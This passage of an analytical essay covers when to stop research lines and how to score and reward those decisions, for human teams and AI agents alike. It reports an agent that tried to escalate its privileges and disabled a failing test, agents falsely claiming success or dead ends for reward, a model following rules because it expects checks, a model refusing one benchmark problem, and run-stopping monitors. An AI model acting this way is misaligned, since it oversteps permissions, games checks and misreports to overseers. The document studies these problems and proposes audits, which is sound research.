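Du and Chung ran the planning question three more times without the supervisor and the reviews, and recovery fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. The average time an agent spent on one direction also fell, from 67.0 to 55.5 ticks. The largest loss was in findings that required agents to build on earlier results by changing the game-playing agent's internal plan and checking whether its behaviour changed too.

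One would expect that pattern if agents had been leaving good directions too early. But each condition had only three runs, and even if all three runs with the mechanisms beat all three without them, that would happen by chance one time in twenty. Projects were also longer partly because the supervisor enforced a 60-tick minimum. The measure of project length includes projects that ended because an agent retired or the run finished, so it doesn't only reflect when agents chose to give up.

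Some of the gain may be unrelated to persistence, since the reviews also brought in a second model's opinion and covered planning, novelty and exaggerated claims. In 71.7% of 92 cases, agents followed a review with experiments that deepened or checked their existing direction, but Du and Chung don't report how often agents did this without a review. In their example of a useful review, the research agent had been studying how a game-playing agent keeps track of walls, which had little to do with planning. The review led it to apply the same method to movable boxes instead. A rule that forbade any change might have prevented this improvement.

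Persistence may still have contributed. The supervisor wasn't allowed to run experiments, so the version with the mechanisms recovered more findings with one fewer agent doing research. Testing the supervisor and the reviews separately, with more runs of each, would show how much of the gain came from persistence.

### A test made only of good questions

Du and Chung's test can't show what agents gain by abandoning a bad question, because all three of its questions had already led to good results for human researchers. Such a test can favour the wrong rule for when to abandon a question, even if the examiner grades every answer correctly.

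The earlier worked example, in which 40% of lines are viable, shows how badly this can go.

| Rule | Success rate on viable lines | Average profit on viable lines | Average profit on all lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after 4 failures | 59% | 8.9 | 1.14 |
| Stop after 7 failures | 79% | 11.9 | 0.54 |
| Stop after 14 failures | 96% | 14.3 | −2.66 |

A test containing only viable lines ranks the three rules in exactly the wrong order. Waiting for seven failures instead of four gains 3.0 on average on viable lines, but always loses 3 on hopeless ones because the work continues for three more months. The longer wait is therefore worthwhile only if at least half of all lines are viable. If an examiner reports the results for viable and hopeless lines separately, readers can apply their own estimate of the mix.

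The shadow evaluations have a similar bias, but their papers were unpublished, so the agents can't have read them during training. The planning paper appeared in April 2025, and some of the models in Station had training data from after that date. Du and Chung point out that the models gave few of the findings when asked for them directly, and that an agent needed experimental evidence to get credit. But an agent that partly remembers an answer has a reason to persist that an ordinary researcher lacks. Chung also co-authored the planning paper, so one of the people who designed the commitment rule knew that sustained work on this question would produce results.

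The examiner's answer can be incomplete. In a separate experiment without a withheld paper, Station's agents studied how one language model can acquire another's preference for cats by training on number sequences the other model wrote. The preference transferred best when the training method's add-on matrices were of moderate size, and failed to transfer when they were large. Human researchers had independently reported the same result, but later work found that this pattern disappears when the learning rate is tuned for each size and there is enough training data. If the earlier human paper had been the answer key, an examiner would have given agents credit for dropping the large matrices, even though the transfer only needed different settings. The agents also restored the transfer by training only the model's early layers.

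An examiner could get a more realistic mix by taking every question a laboratory started work on in a given year, including those that produced no results. The examiner would first need to check whether more work on the failed questions would have produced any. Otherwise, the test would reward agents for giving up wherever the laboratory did.

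## Scoring the forecasts and reasons behind a decision

Even if a company can't find out what a dropped line of research would have yielded, it can still judge the forecasts and reasons the team gave for dropping it. Suppose the battery team writes that it is stopping because it gives coatings a 20% chance of success within another year. A reviewer can check whether the team kept to the conditions it set at the start and whether its past probability estimates have been accurate. Other experts can read the team's file and say whether they find the reasons sound.

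### Stopping criteria written in advance

Before starting on coatings, the team could write, "We will stop if no coating has saved 2 percentage points of capacity after four months, with 28 cells in each group." A reviewer can later check whether the team followed this rule, even without knowing how coatings would have turned out.

A written criterion makes it harder for a team to change its standard quietly. If the team later decides that a 1-point gain would have been enough, the document will show that it originally required more. The team can also work out in advance how often the criterion will end a viable line. In the worked example, stopping after four failures ends 41% of viable lines, and a funder who finds that too high can ask for a longer trial before anyone has results to defend.

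But a team can write a criterion so loose that it will never apply, such as stopping "when no promising avenue remains". It can also write a firm criterion that is wrong and then follow it. The criterion should count only the months in which a positive control worked, but it still can't cover everything. If a rival publishes a much better electrolyte in the second month, the team should probably stop at once, regardless of its criterion.

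It therefore makes sense to let a team depart from the criterion, as long as it records each departure and the reason for it. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues did this in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (2025), which repeated published experiments. They published an analysis plan for each of 41 candidate studies before collecting data, and later listed their deviations. They say there is still only limited evidence that such plans make findings more credible. That evidence is also about published findings rather than decisions to stop.

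### Scoring a probability

A team can keep its word and still have badly mistaken beliefs. Testing those beliefs requires probabilities that somebody can compare with results. The Brier score charges a forecaster the squared gap between the forecast *p* and the result *y*, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If the forecaster believes the chance of success is *q* but says *p*, the expected penalty is

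$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The stated forecast doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when *p* equals *q*. Someone who believes the probability is 0.2 therefore expects a penalty of 0.16 for stating 0.2, 0.20 for stating 0 and 0.25 for stating 0.5.

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can't improve their expected score by reporting something other than what they believe, and strictly proper if doing so always worsens it. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, point out that paying every expert $5 is proper but gives nobody a reason to be accurate. Some rules that look sensible aren't proper. Suppose the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and result, without squaring. Someone who believed a line of research had a 0.2 chance of success would expect a penalty of 0.32 for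 reporting 0.2, but only 0.20 for reporting 0. A manager who used this rule would give people an incentive to report 0 for every line they thought more likely to fail than succeed.

The Brier score also rewards forecasters for distinguishing lines of research that will succeed from those that will fail. Suppose two lines out of ten succeed. A forecaster who gave all ten a probability of 0.2 gets an average penalty of 0.16. Another who gave 0.5 to four lines, including both successes, and 0 to the other six gets 0.10. Both predicted the overall success rate correctly, but the second was better at identifying which lines would succeed.

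Telling a good forecaster from a slightly worse one takes many forecasts. If every event has a true chance of 0.2, a company needs about 500 results to have an 80% chance of showing, at the usual 5% significance level, that forecasting 0.2 is better than forecasting 0.3. A team can supply more data by forecasting smaller events, such as whether next week's cells will beat this week's. Most of these forecasts come due before anyone decides to stop, so the company can score nearly all of them. But someone who predicts next week's measurements well may still misjudge the line of research as a whole.

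### Forecasts that nobody gets to test

The forecast "if we continue, success has probability 0.2" can be scored only if the line of research continues, so a forecaster who influences the decision can avoid being scored.

How the company scores forecasts for lines it stops, which are never tested, can make people stop too soon or persist too long. Suppose the company continues any line with a forecast of at least 0.3, and applies the Brier penalty to lines that continue and no penalty to lines that stop. A forecaster who believes the chance of success is 0.4 expects a penalty of 0.24 for saying so, but can avoid the penalty by saying 0.2, which stops the line. Now suppose the company instead pays 1 minus the penalty for lines that continue and nothing for lines that stop. A forecaster who believes the chance is 0.1 earns nothing by being honest, but expects to earn 0.87 by saying 0.3, which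 keeps the line going.

Othman and Sandholm drew attention to this problem in 2010. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) retells their example, in which one option has a 50% chance of a good outcome and the other has a 25% chance. The expert's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. If the expert is honest, the decision maker picks the first option and the expert expects a score of −0.69. If the expert claims that the first option has only a 20% chance, the decision maker picks the second, and the expert expects a higher score, −0.56, because the worse option's outcome is easier to predict.

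Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that treats all outcomes alike, can fix this for a single expert if the decision maker always takes the option that looks best. A company can avoid this limit by using an asymmetric rule, by not always taking the option that looks best, or by consulting more than one expert.

### Giving every option some chance

The same problem affects decision markets, which Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. Traders forecast what would happen under each option, the decision maker acts on the final forecasts, and the market cancels all bets on the options not taken. Each trader's score depends on how much they improve on the previous forecast.

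Chen and colleagues give the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market forecasts are a two-thirds chance of profit for solar and two-fifths for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one-third. If the trader reports both beliefs truthfully, the company picks wind, and the trader earns nothing because the wind forecast hasn't changed. If the trader reports one-third for solar but falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar, which the trader thinks is the worse option, and the trader expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

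Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can be strictly proper only if every option has some chance of being chosen. Suppose the company would never choose some option given certain forecasts. Two traders who disagree only about that option would then face identical expected scores, so the same report would be best for both, even though their honest reports would differ. The requirement has exceptions when there is a single expert, but Chen and colleagues think these are unlikely to be useful.

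If every option has some chance of being chosen, the company can make the market strictly proper by dividing each score by the probability of choosing the option it took. Inverse-propensity weighting uses the same correction, so the random draw that lets a company estimate what dropped lines would yield can also give its forecasters an incentive to report what they believe.

This method makes the scores much noisier. Suppose a line that looks bad still has a one-in-ten chance of continuing. A forecast of 0.2 then receives no penalty nine times out of ten, and otherwise receives a penalty of 0.4 after a failure or 6.4 after a success. If 0.2 is correct, the expected penalty is still 0.16, but the company needs about 14 times as many forecasts to measure it as precisely as it could if the line were certain to continue. The company must also continue the line whenever the draw selects it, and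 forecasters have to believe that it will.

Holzmeister and colleagues ran such a market and used its prices to choose which studies to repeat. They gave 162 social scientists $50 each to trade on whether 41 published online experiments would replicate. They announced in advance that they would repeat the 12 studies with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two drawn at random from the 17 in between. They scaled up the payoffs for the middle group to make up for its studies' smaller chance of selection. The original result held up in 83% of the top group and 33% of the bottom group, so the prices did help predict which studies would replicate.

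A research company would find this harder to copy, because a line of research may take years to give an answer, whereas repeating an online experiment gives one fairly soon. The organisers also tested the 12 studies that traders trusted least, and few funders would do the same with their 12 least promising projects.

The requirement is weaker when forecasters don't know what the others will say. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) describes a setting in which people report simultaneously. As far as each person knows, any option could still be chosen, so under certain conditions the decision maker can use strictly proper scoring without a random draw. A research meeting where people speak in turn, starting with the head of the laboratory, doesn't fit this setting.

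### Paying for results

The company could instead drop symmetry and pay the expert more when the line succeeds. Suppose that, for a forecast of $p$, it pays $2p - p^2$ after a success, charges $p^2$ after a failure, and pays a flat 0.09 if the line stops. An expert who believes the chance of success is 0.4 expects 0.16 from reporting it honestly, more than the 0.09 for stopping. An expert who believes the chance is 0.1 takes the 0.09, because 0.3 is the lowest forecast that keeps the line going, and giving it would lose 0.03 on average. The expert therefore recommends the right decision in both cases.

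*Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, shows that all proper rules of this kind amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. In the example, reporting a probability *p* of success amounts to buying 2*p* shares, each worth 1 if the line succeeds, at a price that rises as the expert buys more. The expert stops buying when the next share costs *p*, so the number of shares bought reveals how likely the expert thinks success is.

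The company learns less from these rules than it would from a decision market. An expert who believes the chance is 0.1 earns the same 0.09 for saying 0.1 or 0.25, so the company learns only that the expert puts the chance below 0.3. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, for the option it takes, the company can reward accuracy only about the expected value, not about, say, the chance of a spectacular success. Rewarding anything more would again tempt the expert to favour predictable options. An expert also may not profit when the project fails, which is a drawback in research because a sceptic who correctly predicts failure has done something useful.

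The company must also put a value on success, which people in research often disagree about. The expert may care about the decision for other reasons. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), Boutilier proposes compensating experts for what they lose when the decision goes against them. If a drug firm has only one candidate, this could mean paying its manager the value of the manager's job.

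### A second forecaster

Hudson shows that a company with two forecasters can always take the best option without randomising or putting a value on outcomes in the payment rule. Each forecaster's score is their own accuracy minus the other's, and the company acts on the more favourable forecast for each option. A forecaster no longer gains by steering the company toward a predictable option, because doing so makes the other forecaster's task easier by the same amount.

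Suppose both forecasters believe that a line has a 0.4 chance of success, and one says 0.1 to get it stopped. The other can say 0.4, which keeps the line going, and expects to win by 0.09. If one exaggerates a hopeless line's prospects, the other can win by giving an honest forecast.

The proof assumes that the forecasters have the same beliefs. Researchers rarely do, though two copies of an AI model might come close. The scores also can't be used to tell who has good judgement, because in equilibrium everyone expects a score of zero. Two forecasters who agree on 0.4 will both get zero whether the true chance is 0.4 or 0.04.

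A second expert can also check whether the stated reasons leave out something important. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) gives the example of a company deciding whether to replace its software. The new system has a 75% chance of meeting its target and the old one 70%, so someone told only this would switch. But the new system also has a 20% chance of a major failure, compared with 5% for the old one. Given how the company values each outcome, the old system is slightly better, at 7.60 against 7.45.

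Hudson and colleagues propose that one expert write the summary and a second be allowed to add detail. If the detail changes the decision, the second expert gains and the first loses. The first expert therefore does best by giving the simplest summary that no further detail would overturn. They prove that no payment to a single expert can achieve this in general. They tried the method on recognising handwritten digits and comparing computer programs, not on research decisions. It could expose a final report that omits a broken charger, but only if the second expert knows about the charger.

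### How far experts agree

Most laboratories would rather ask a few colleagues to read the file than set up a market. The value of those colleagues' opinions depends partly on whether others would agree with them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark from Anthropic published in August, measured this agreement for proposals in AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6, on a scale from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The table shows how often one researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of researchers in a different pair.

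| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues report that discussion, combined with keeping only confident judgements, raised agreement from 53% to 68%. Across all judgements, agreement fell slightly after discussion. The rise among confident researchers rests on only 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after, so some of it may be due to chance.

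About a third of the disagreements came from problems that a conversation can fix, such as misreading the proposal, finding the text confusing or not knowing about earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would work, and 21% came from different views of what makes a proposal valuable.

If there is a right answer, and reviewers make mistakes independently and equally often, 53% agreement means each is right about 62% of the time. A majority of five such reviewers would be right 72% of the time. A single colleague's opinion that a team was wrong to stop is therefore weak evidence.

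The final benchmark consists of 92 pairs in which a confident researcher, after discussion, scored one proposal at least 2 points above the other. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with 77% of these choices. The best AI model they tested, Claude Fable 5, matched 60%, and the rest were close to chance. Fable 5 matched 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it, although they were instructed not to. The benchmark's pairs are the clearest cases, so both people and models will probably do worse on ordinary ones.

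An earlier benchmark, TastyBench, avoided the problem of expert disagreement by ranking 38 papers from early 2024 according to how quickly they gathered citations. It then asked models to pick the better of two papers from a description of their ideas. Leading models from late 2025 did poorly. However, fashion and famous authors affect citation speed, and a line of research dropped before publication has no citations at all.

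Both benchmarks test judgement of proposals, not of decisions to stop. A person reviewing a decision to stop must also read the results and judge whether the tests were strong enough and what else the team could have done. A closer test would be to show reviewers a project's log up to the month of the decision and ask them whether they would continue.

### Hiding the result from reviewers

The researchers in the TASTE study were judging plans rather than finished projects, so the outcomes couldn't influence them. But people who review old decisions often know the outcome, which can sway their ratings. The simplest remedy is to collect the reviews in the week a decision is made and store them until someone evaluates it.

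For older decisions, someone who won't be rating them has to reconstruct the file as it stood on the day of the decision. That person should remove later messages and results, and also the decision itself, because a reviewer who sees that the team stopped may look for reasons to agree. The choice of cases can also reveal the outcome. If a company reviews only the dropped lines of research that a rival later made work, its reviewers will soon notice. A random sample of all its decisions, including decisions to continue, avoids this.

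Famous cases are almost impossible to disguise. A diabetes researcher would recognise Pfizer's file on GLP-1 from the first page. After giving their ratings, reviewers should therefore say whether they recognised the case and what they think happened next, so that the company can set aside the ratings of those who knew the outcome. An AI reviewer may have read about the result in training, and asking it may not reveal whether it did. It is safer to use a model whose training data ends before the result came out, although an older model may be a worse judge.

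A company can also measure how much results sway its reviewers by giving the same file to two randomly chosen groups and telling only one of them what happened. If the group told of a rival's success rates the decision much lower than the other group does, the company should discount reviews of similar decisions by people who knew the result.

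## Rewards for AI systems that decide when to stop

A developer who can score an agent's decisions to stop can also use the score as a reward in training, which makes the agent do more of whatever scored well. A reviewer can tolerate a score that is wrong in a few unusual cases. But over thousands of training runs an agent will come across those cases, and the reward will train it to seek them out.

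### Paying only for success

Suppose a developer gives an agent a reward of 20 for a success in the worked example and no penalty for time. After fourteen failed months, another month has a 0.6% chance of success, but it still adds 0.11 to the agent's expected reward, so the agent does best by never stopping. If the developer subtracts 1 for each month of work, the agent does best by following the right rule, which is to stop after four failures.

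Many coding agents behave as though they had unlimited time. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, planted faults in software-repair tasks that agents could otherwise solve. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to fix code in a folder it wasn't allowed to change. By its fifth step, it had enough evidence that only someone with higher privileges could help. But it kept retrying, tried to gain those privileges, disabled the failing test and stopped only when its 80 steps ran out. Across eight models, agents that needed outside help collected enough evidence of this in 98.6% of runs but used up the whole budget in 33.5%.

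Chen and colleagues blame training that rewards agents for completing tasks. That is plausible, but they compared only finished models and did not test different ways of training them. The agents also had no explicit way to ask for help. Giving them one reduced the share of runs that exhausted the budget from 34.0% to 6.7%, though a few agents then gave up on tasks they would have completed by retrying.

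Penalizing time spent leaves two other problems. If every success earns the same reward, an agent that chooses its own topics will prefer a 90% chance of a trivial result to a 20% chance of an important one. If the grader accepts 30% of false claims of success, an agent with a hopeless line of research can get an average reward of 6 by falsely claiming success.

### Paying for a dead end

The developer could also reward agents for showing that a line of research is a dead end. An agent may then claim a dead end without doing the work to establish it.

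Suppose a line of research has a 20% chance of succeeding, and a set of tests with a cost of 3 would show whether it will. The developer gives the agent a reward of 10 for a success, 6 for reporting a dead end and saying the tests showed it, and nothing for stopping without either. In the last row of the table, the developer audits a random fifth of the dead-end reports. An agent caught lying loses the 6 and receives a penalty of 5.

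| What the agent does | Average reward | Cost of work | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the tests and reports truthfully | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8 | 3 | 3.8 |
| Runs no tests and says so | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs no tests and reports a dead end, with no audits | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Runs no tests and reports a dead end, with audits | 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 5 = 3.8 | 0 | 3.8 |

Without audits, the false report earns 2.2 more than honest work. Auditing a fifth of reports removes exactly that gain, so any higher rate makes honesty pay better. In general, let *R* be the reward for success, *B* the reward for a dead end, *c* the cost of the tests and *q* the chance that the line succeeds. With audit rate *a* and penalty *F*, the false report gains nothing if

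$$a(B+F) \ge c - q(R-B)$$

The right-hand side is the gain from lying when nobody checks. The agent saves the cost of the tests but gives up its chance of earning the larger reward.

The developer can audit fewer reports if the penalty is larger. With a penalty of 16, auditing 10% of reports is enough, but if the developer only takes back the 6, it has to audit 37%. The agent is also more tempted to skip the tests when the line looks worse, because it gives up less by not testing it. With a penalty of 5, auditing 28% of reports is enough for any line whose tests cost 3, however poor its prospects.

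The auditor should check whether the agent ran the tests, not whether the line later succeeds. If the auditor only continued the line, four in five false reports would look correct because those lines really were dead ends, and the developer would have to audit every report to remove the gain from false reporting. Reading the log usually takes less work and also catches false reports about hopeless lines.

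Auditors make mistakes, though. If they catch only 70% of false reports and wrongly penalise 10% of honest ones, the required rate rises from 20% to 32%. Raising the penalty instead would make it riskier to report a dead end honestly, and agents might again persist with hopeless lines of research to avoid doing so.

The reward of 6 also lets an agent profit from testing a line it already knows to be hopeless, because the tests cost only 3. Audits can't prevent this, and an agent with a choice of topics would pick ideas that are easy to rule out. Lowering the reward to 3 removes the profit, and with these numbers the developer still needs to audit only a fifth of reports on the original line.

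### Paying for agreement with experts

When nobody can check the result, the developer could reward an agent for deciding as experts would. Anthropic used agreement with researchers as the measure in TASTE because it had no other standard for judging proposals. Agreement may be the best measure available, but using it as a reward means the agent is rewarded for predicting the experts' decisions even when the experts are wrong.

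Suppose one expert is right 62% of the time, as the level of agreement in TASTE suggested. An agent that is right 80% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the expert's, will agree with that expert only 57% of the time. Another agent might learn the expert's habits well enough to agree 90% of the time. The second agent earns much more reward, although its judgement is hardly better than the expert's.

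In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models the literature up to 2025. Instead of using expert ratings, they scored the models' proposals by how closely these matched what the same research communities published in 2026. The models matched the communities' broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. This score is a reasonable measure of whether models share researchers' taste, but as a training reward it would penalise an agent for pursuing a good idea that the field had dropped and reward it for pursuing a bad one that was popular.

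### Teaching an agent to imitate a stopping rule

A developer can also train an agent on examples of when to stop instead of rewarding it for stopping. In November 2026 Yang and colleagues reported an experiment they call stop distillation. They took past runs of the coding model Qwen3.6-27B and cut them at the point where the model's tests had passed twice on the same patch. They then fine-tuned the model on 215 examples of submitting the patch at that point and 896 examples of continuing at earlier points.

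Replay can't evaluate a retrained agent, so Yang and colleagues tested this one on new runs. Over six rounds of training with different random seeds, the cost of running the agent on 256 other tasks fell by an average of 30.0%. The share of tasks solved fell by an average of 1.2 percentage points, with changes ranging from −3.1 to +1.2 points between seeds. The saving is well supported, but they could not rule out a loss of more than 2 points, the limit they had set in advance.

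The comparison runs show that the placement of the stops matters. Fine-tuning on the same runs without any stops raised the cost by 9.0%. When the stops came at random earlier points, the agent learned to give up and solved only 2.2% of tasks, while the untrained agent solved about 63%. When the stops came at realistic times but not just after a passing test, the share of tasks solved was 14.6 percentage points lower than with the properly trained agent.

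Even a slight tendency to stop is enough to do this kind of damage, because an agent has many chances to stop during a run. An agent with a 5% chance of stopping at each step would finish a typical 50-step run only 8% of the time.

Instructions were much less effective than training. Telling the agent to submit once the relevant tests passed saved 8.4%. When Yang and colleagues asked it at its first passing test whether to submit, it answered yes in only 6–7% of 439 cases. Its patch was already correct in most of the others.

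This agent learned to recognise finished work rather than to abandon a hopeless line of research, and two passing tests are a much clearer signal than any the battery team has. It also learned by imitation. If a developer instead rewarded an agent each time its tests passed twice, the agent could earn the reward by running an easy test twice.

### Paying for results per hour of computing

A reward can also encourage good stopping without scoring it directly, if the agent has limited resources to get a result. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how efficiently models use limited resources on eight problems in AI research, such as choosing a language model's training data. The model being tested proposes experiments, a separate coding agent carries them out, and the model interprets the results. The coding agent is the same in every run, and each run gets 40 hours on one H100, a processor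 used for training AI models.

Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits with the same coding agent, at least two on each problem. Models are compared with the best human attempt on each problem. If a model needs 20 hours to reach a score that took the best expert 40, its multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.30 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) on seven of the problems and refused the eighth. Its final scores were only slightly better than the best experts', with 1.14 times their improvement over a weak starting solution.

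A model that drops bad ideas promptly should do well on the benchmark because it has more time for better ones. But the rules require every run to use its whole budget, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model would abandon the problem altogether.

It doesn't record when a model drops a direction either. The nearest figure is the number of experiments cancelled, which averaged 1.55 per run for Opus 5.5 and 5.38 for the best experts, who also proposed twice as many experiments. But a researcher can drop a direction by letting an experiment finish and never returning to the idea, and Claude Fable 5.1 typically cancelled experiments only because of technical faults. To identify dropped directions, someone would have to read each run's experiments in order and mark where one direction ended and another began.

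A high score doesn't prove that a model weighs evidence well. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the people with the strongest runs first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, yet its multiplier was 1.72. The interval around that estimate was wide enough to include 1, the experts' multiplier.

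They also made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments. It then often wrote down in advance what would make it end an experiment, and it cancelled 3.40 experiments per run instead of 1.25. It was about 1.4 times as efficient at reaching the same scores, but the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so efficiency may not have improved. This version also searched the literature more widely, so the written criteria may not explain any gain.

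The main objection to TasteVal, which Jaffe and Sherburn raise themselves, is that it measures how well a model can improve a given number, and that is only part of research. They write that progress so far "has relied on shallow and moderate optimization", meaning tuning settings and adapting known methods. A model they used to label 540 submissions found none with a genuinely new component. The experts' submissions had none either, so the lack of new components may be partly due to the problems and the time limit.

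When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four problems, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop is not statistically significant with so few problems, and the experts had been able to see their scores. But the drop fits the objection, because most open-ended research has no such score to follow.

A developer who trained on this benchmark would also need to watch for cheating. The most common violation was training on data that agents were supposed to use only to check their progress. The auditors found no violations in the strongest models' final submissions. But in about half of 16 runs they reviewed, Fable 5.1 mentioned a possible grader or verifier, and it often chose the stricter reading of the rules. It may follow the rules partly because it expects to be checked, which is a reason to make audits hard to predict.

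### Why good scores and bad research can coexist

These results seem to contradict the shadow evaluations of mid-2026, in which agents dropped good hypotheses after weak tests and then kept polishing bad papers. Newer models explain part of the difference, but Claude Opus 4.8, which ran those agents, was also tested on TasteVal. Its multiplier was 0.84, with an interval from 0.45 to 1.78, so it came close to the best human experts.

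Deciding when to stop is different in TasteVal than in the open-ended projects, because the problem is fixed and a bad idea soon gets a bad score. The rules also prevent several of the mistakes that ruined those projects: a model can't replace the goal with an easier one, submit a paper reporting a negative result, or, like the detector agent, leave most of its budget unspent.

Newer models still have trouble deciding what is worth doing. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared models' research with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Lee and colleagues tested models including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on long projects, and no submission met every condition the scientists had set. A model can therefore experiment efficiently on a fixed problem and still judge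 poorly which line of research to abandon.

### Rewarding the process or the result

A developer can reward an AI system based on the result (whether the work succeeded and how many resources it used) or the process (whether each decision was reasonable given the evidence at the time).

Rewarding results doesn't require anyone to know in advance what good judgement looks like. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models to predict from the last three steps of a coding run whether it would fail. The only training signal was whether each past run had eventually passed. Before training, one of these models ranked runs no better than chance. Afterwards, given a failing run and a successful one with similar spending, it rated the failing run as more likely to fail about 61% of the time.

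They then used a group of these models as a monitor and stopped runs that it predicted would probably fail. On one benchmark, this kept 99.0% of successful runs and lowered the cost per success by 4.5%, though it stopped only 5.0% of failed runs. On a harder benchmark, the cost per success fell by 24.2%, but the monitor also stopped 40 runs that would have succeeded.

Cost per success makes monitoring look like a good trade because it doesn't count the lost successes. With monitoring, successes fell from 144 to 104, and the cost per success fell by 24.2%. The total saving equals the original cost of about 65 successes, or about 1.6 for each of the 40 lost. Monitoring was therefore worthwhile only if a success was worth less than about 1.6 times its original cost. A reward equal to the value of the successes minus the total cost would make this trade explicit.

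An agent rewarded for results also learns slowly, because luck affects them so much. In the worked example, stopping after four failures earns 1.14 on average and stopping after seven earns 0.54. Profits vary so much between lines of research that a developer would need about 4,600 lines under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual 5% test. By contrast, a reviewer who knows the odds can mark the fifth month of work as a mistake the first time an agent does it.

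A process reward can also rely on what the agent can see. Yang and colleagues trained their agent with labels based on hidden tests, which showed whether stopping would have given up a later repair. That agent cost 8.1% less to run than the one trained with the twice-passed rule, but its solve rate was 3.7 points lower. About half of its runs on one set of tasks ended without any passing test. The labels were more accurate, but the agent could not tell from its own work which patches it would later repair. The evidence is limited because the twice-passed agent's results also varied by several points across training seeds.

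Chen and colleagues plant faults in their tasks, which lets them score an agent's process directly. For each fault that doesn't clear by itself, they define what an agent must see before it has enough evidence to act. They can then count the steps an agent wastes after that point and check whether it gave up before reaching it. Some faults clear on a retry, so an agent that asks for help at the first error fails those tasks, while one that never asks fails others.

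Research rarely provides such a definite point. Agents had enough evidence about the planted faults after seven or eight steps on average, whereas the battery team might reasonably disagree about coatings for months. A process reward for research would have to rely on reviewers' estimates, and an agent could learn to write records that reviewers like. Good reviewing is also expensive. When Liang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 watch runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6, it predicted failure better than any other monitor they tried, but paying for it raised the cost per success by 34.7%.

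When a reliable test exists that the agent can't influence, developers should reward the agent for results, minus a penalty for the resources it uses. A dropped line of research has no result to reward, so they need to reward the agent's process and audit its reports. They can check that reward by continuing a random sample of the lines that reviewers thought the agent was right to drop. If far more of these succeed than the reviewers expected, the reward is training agents to stop too soon.
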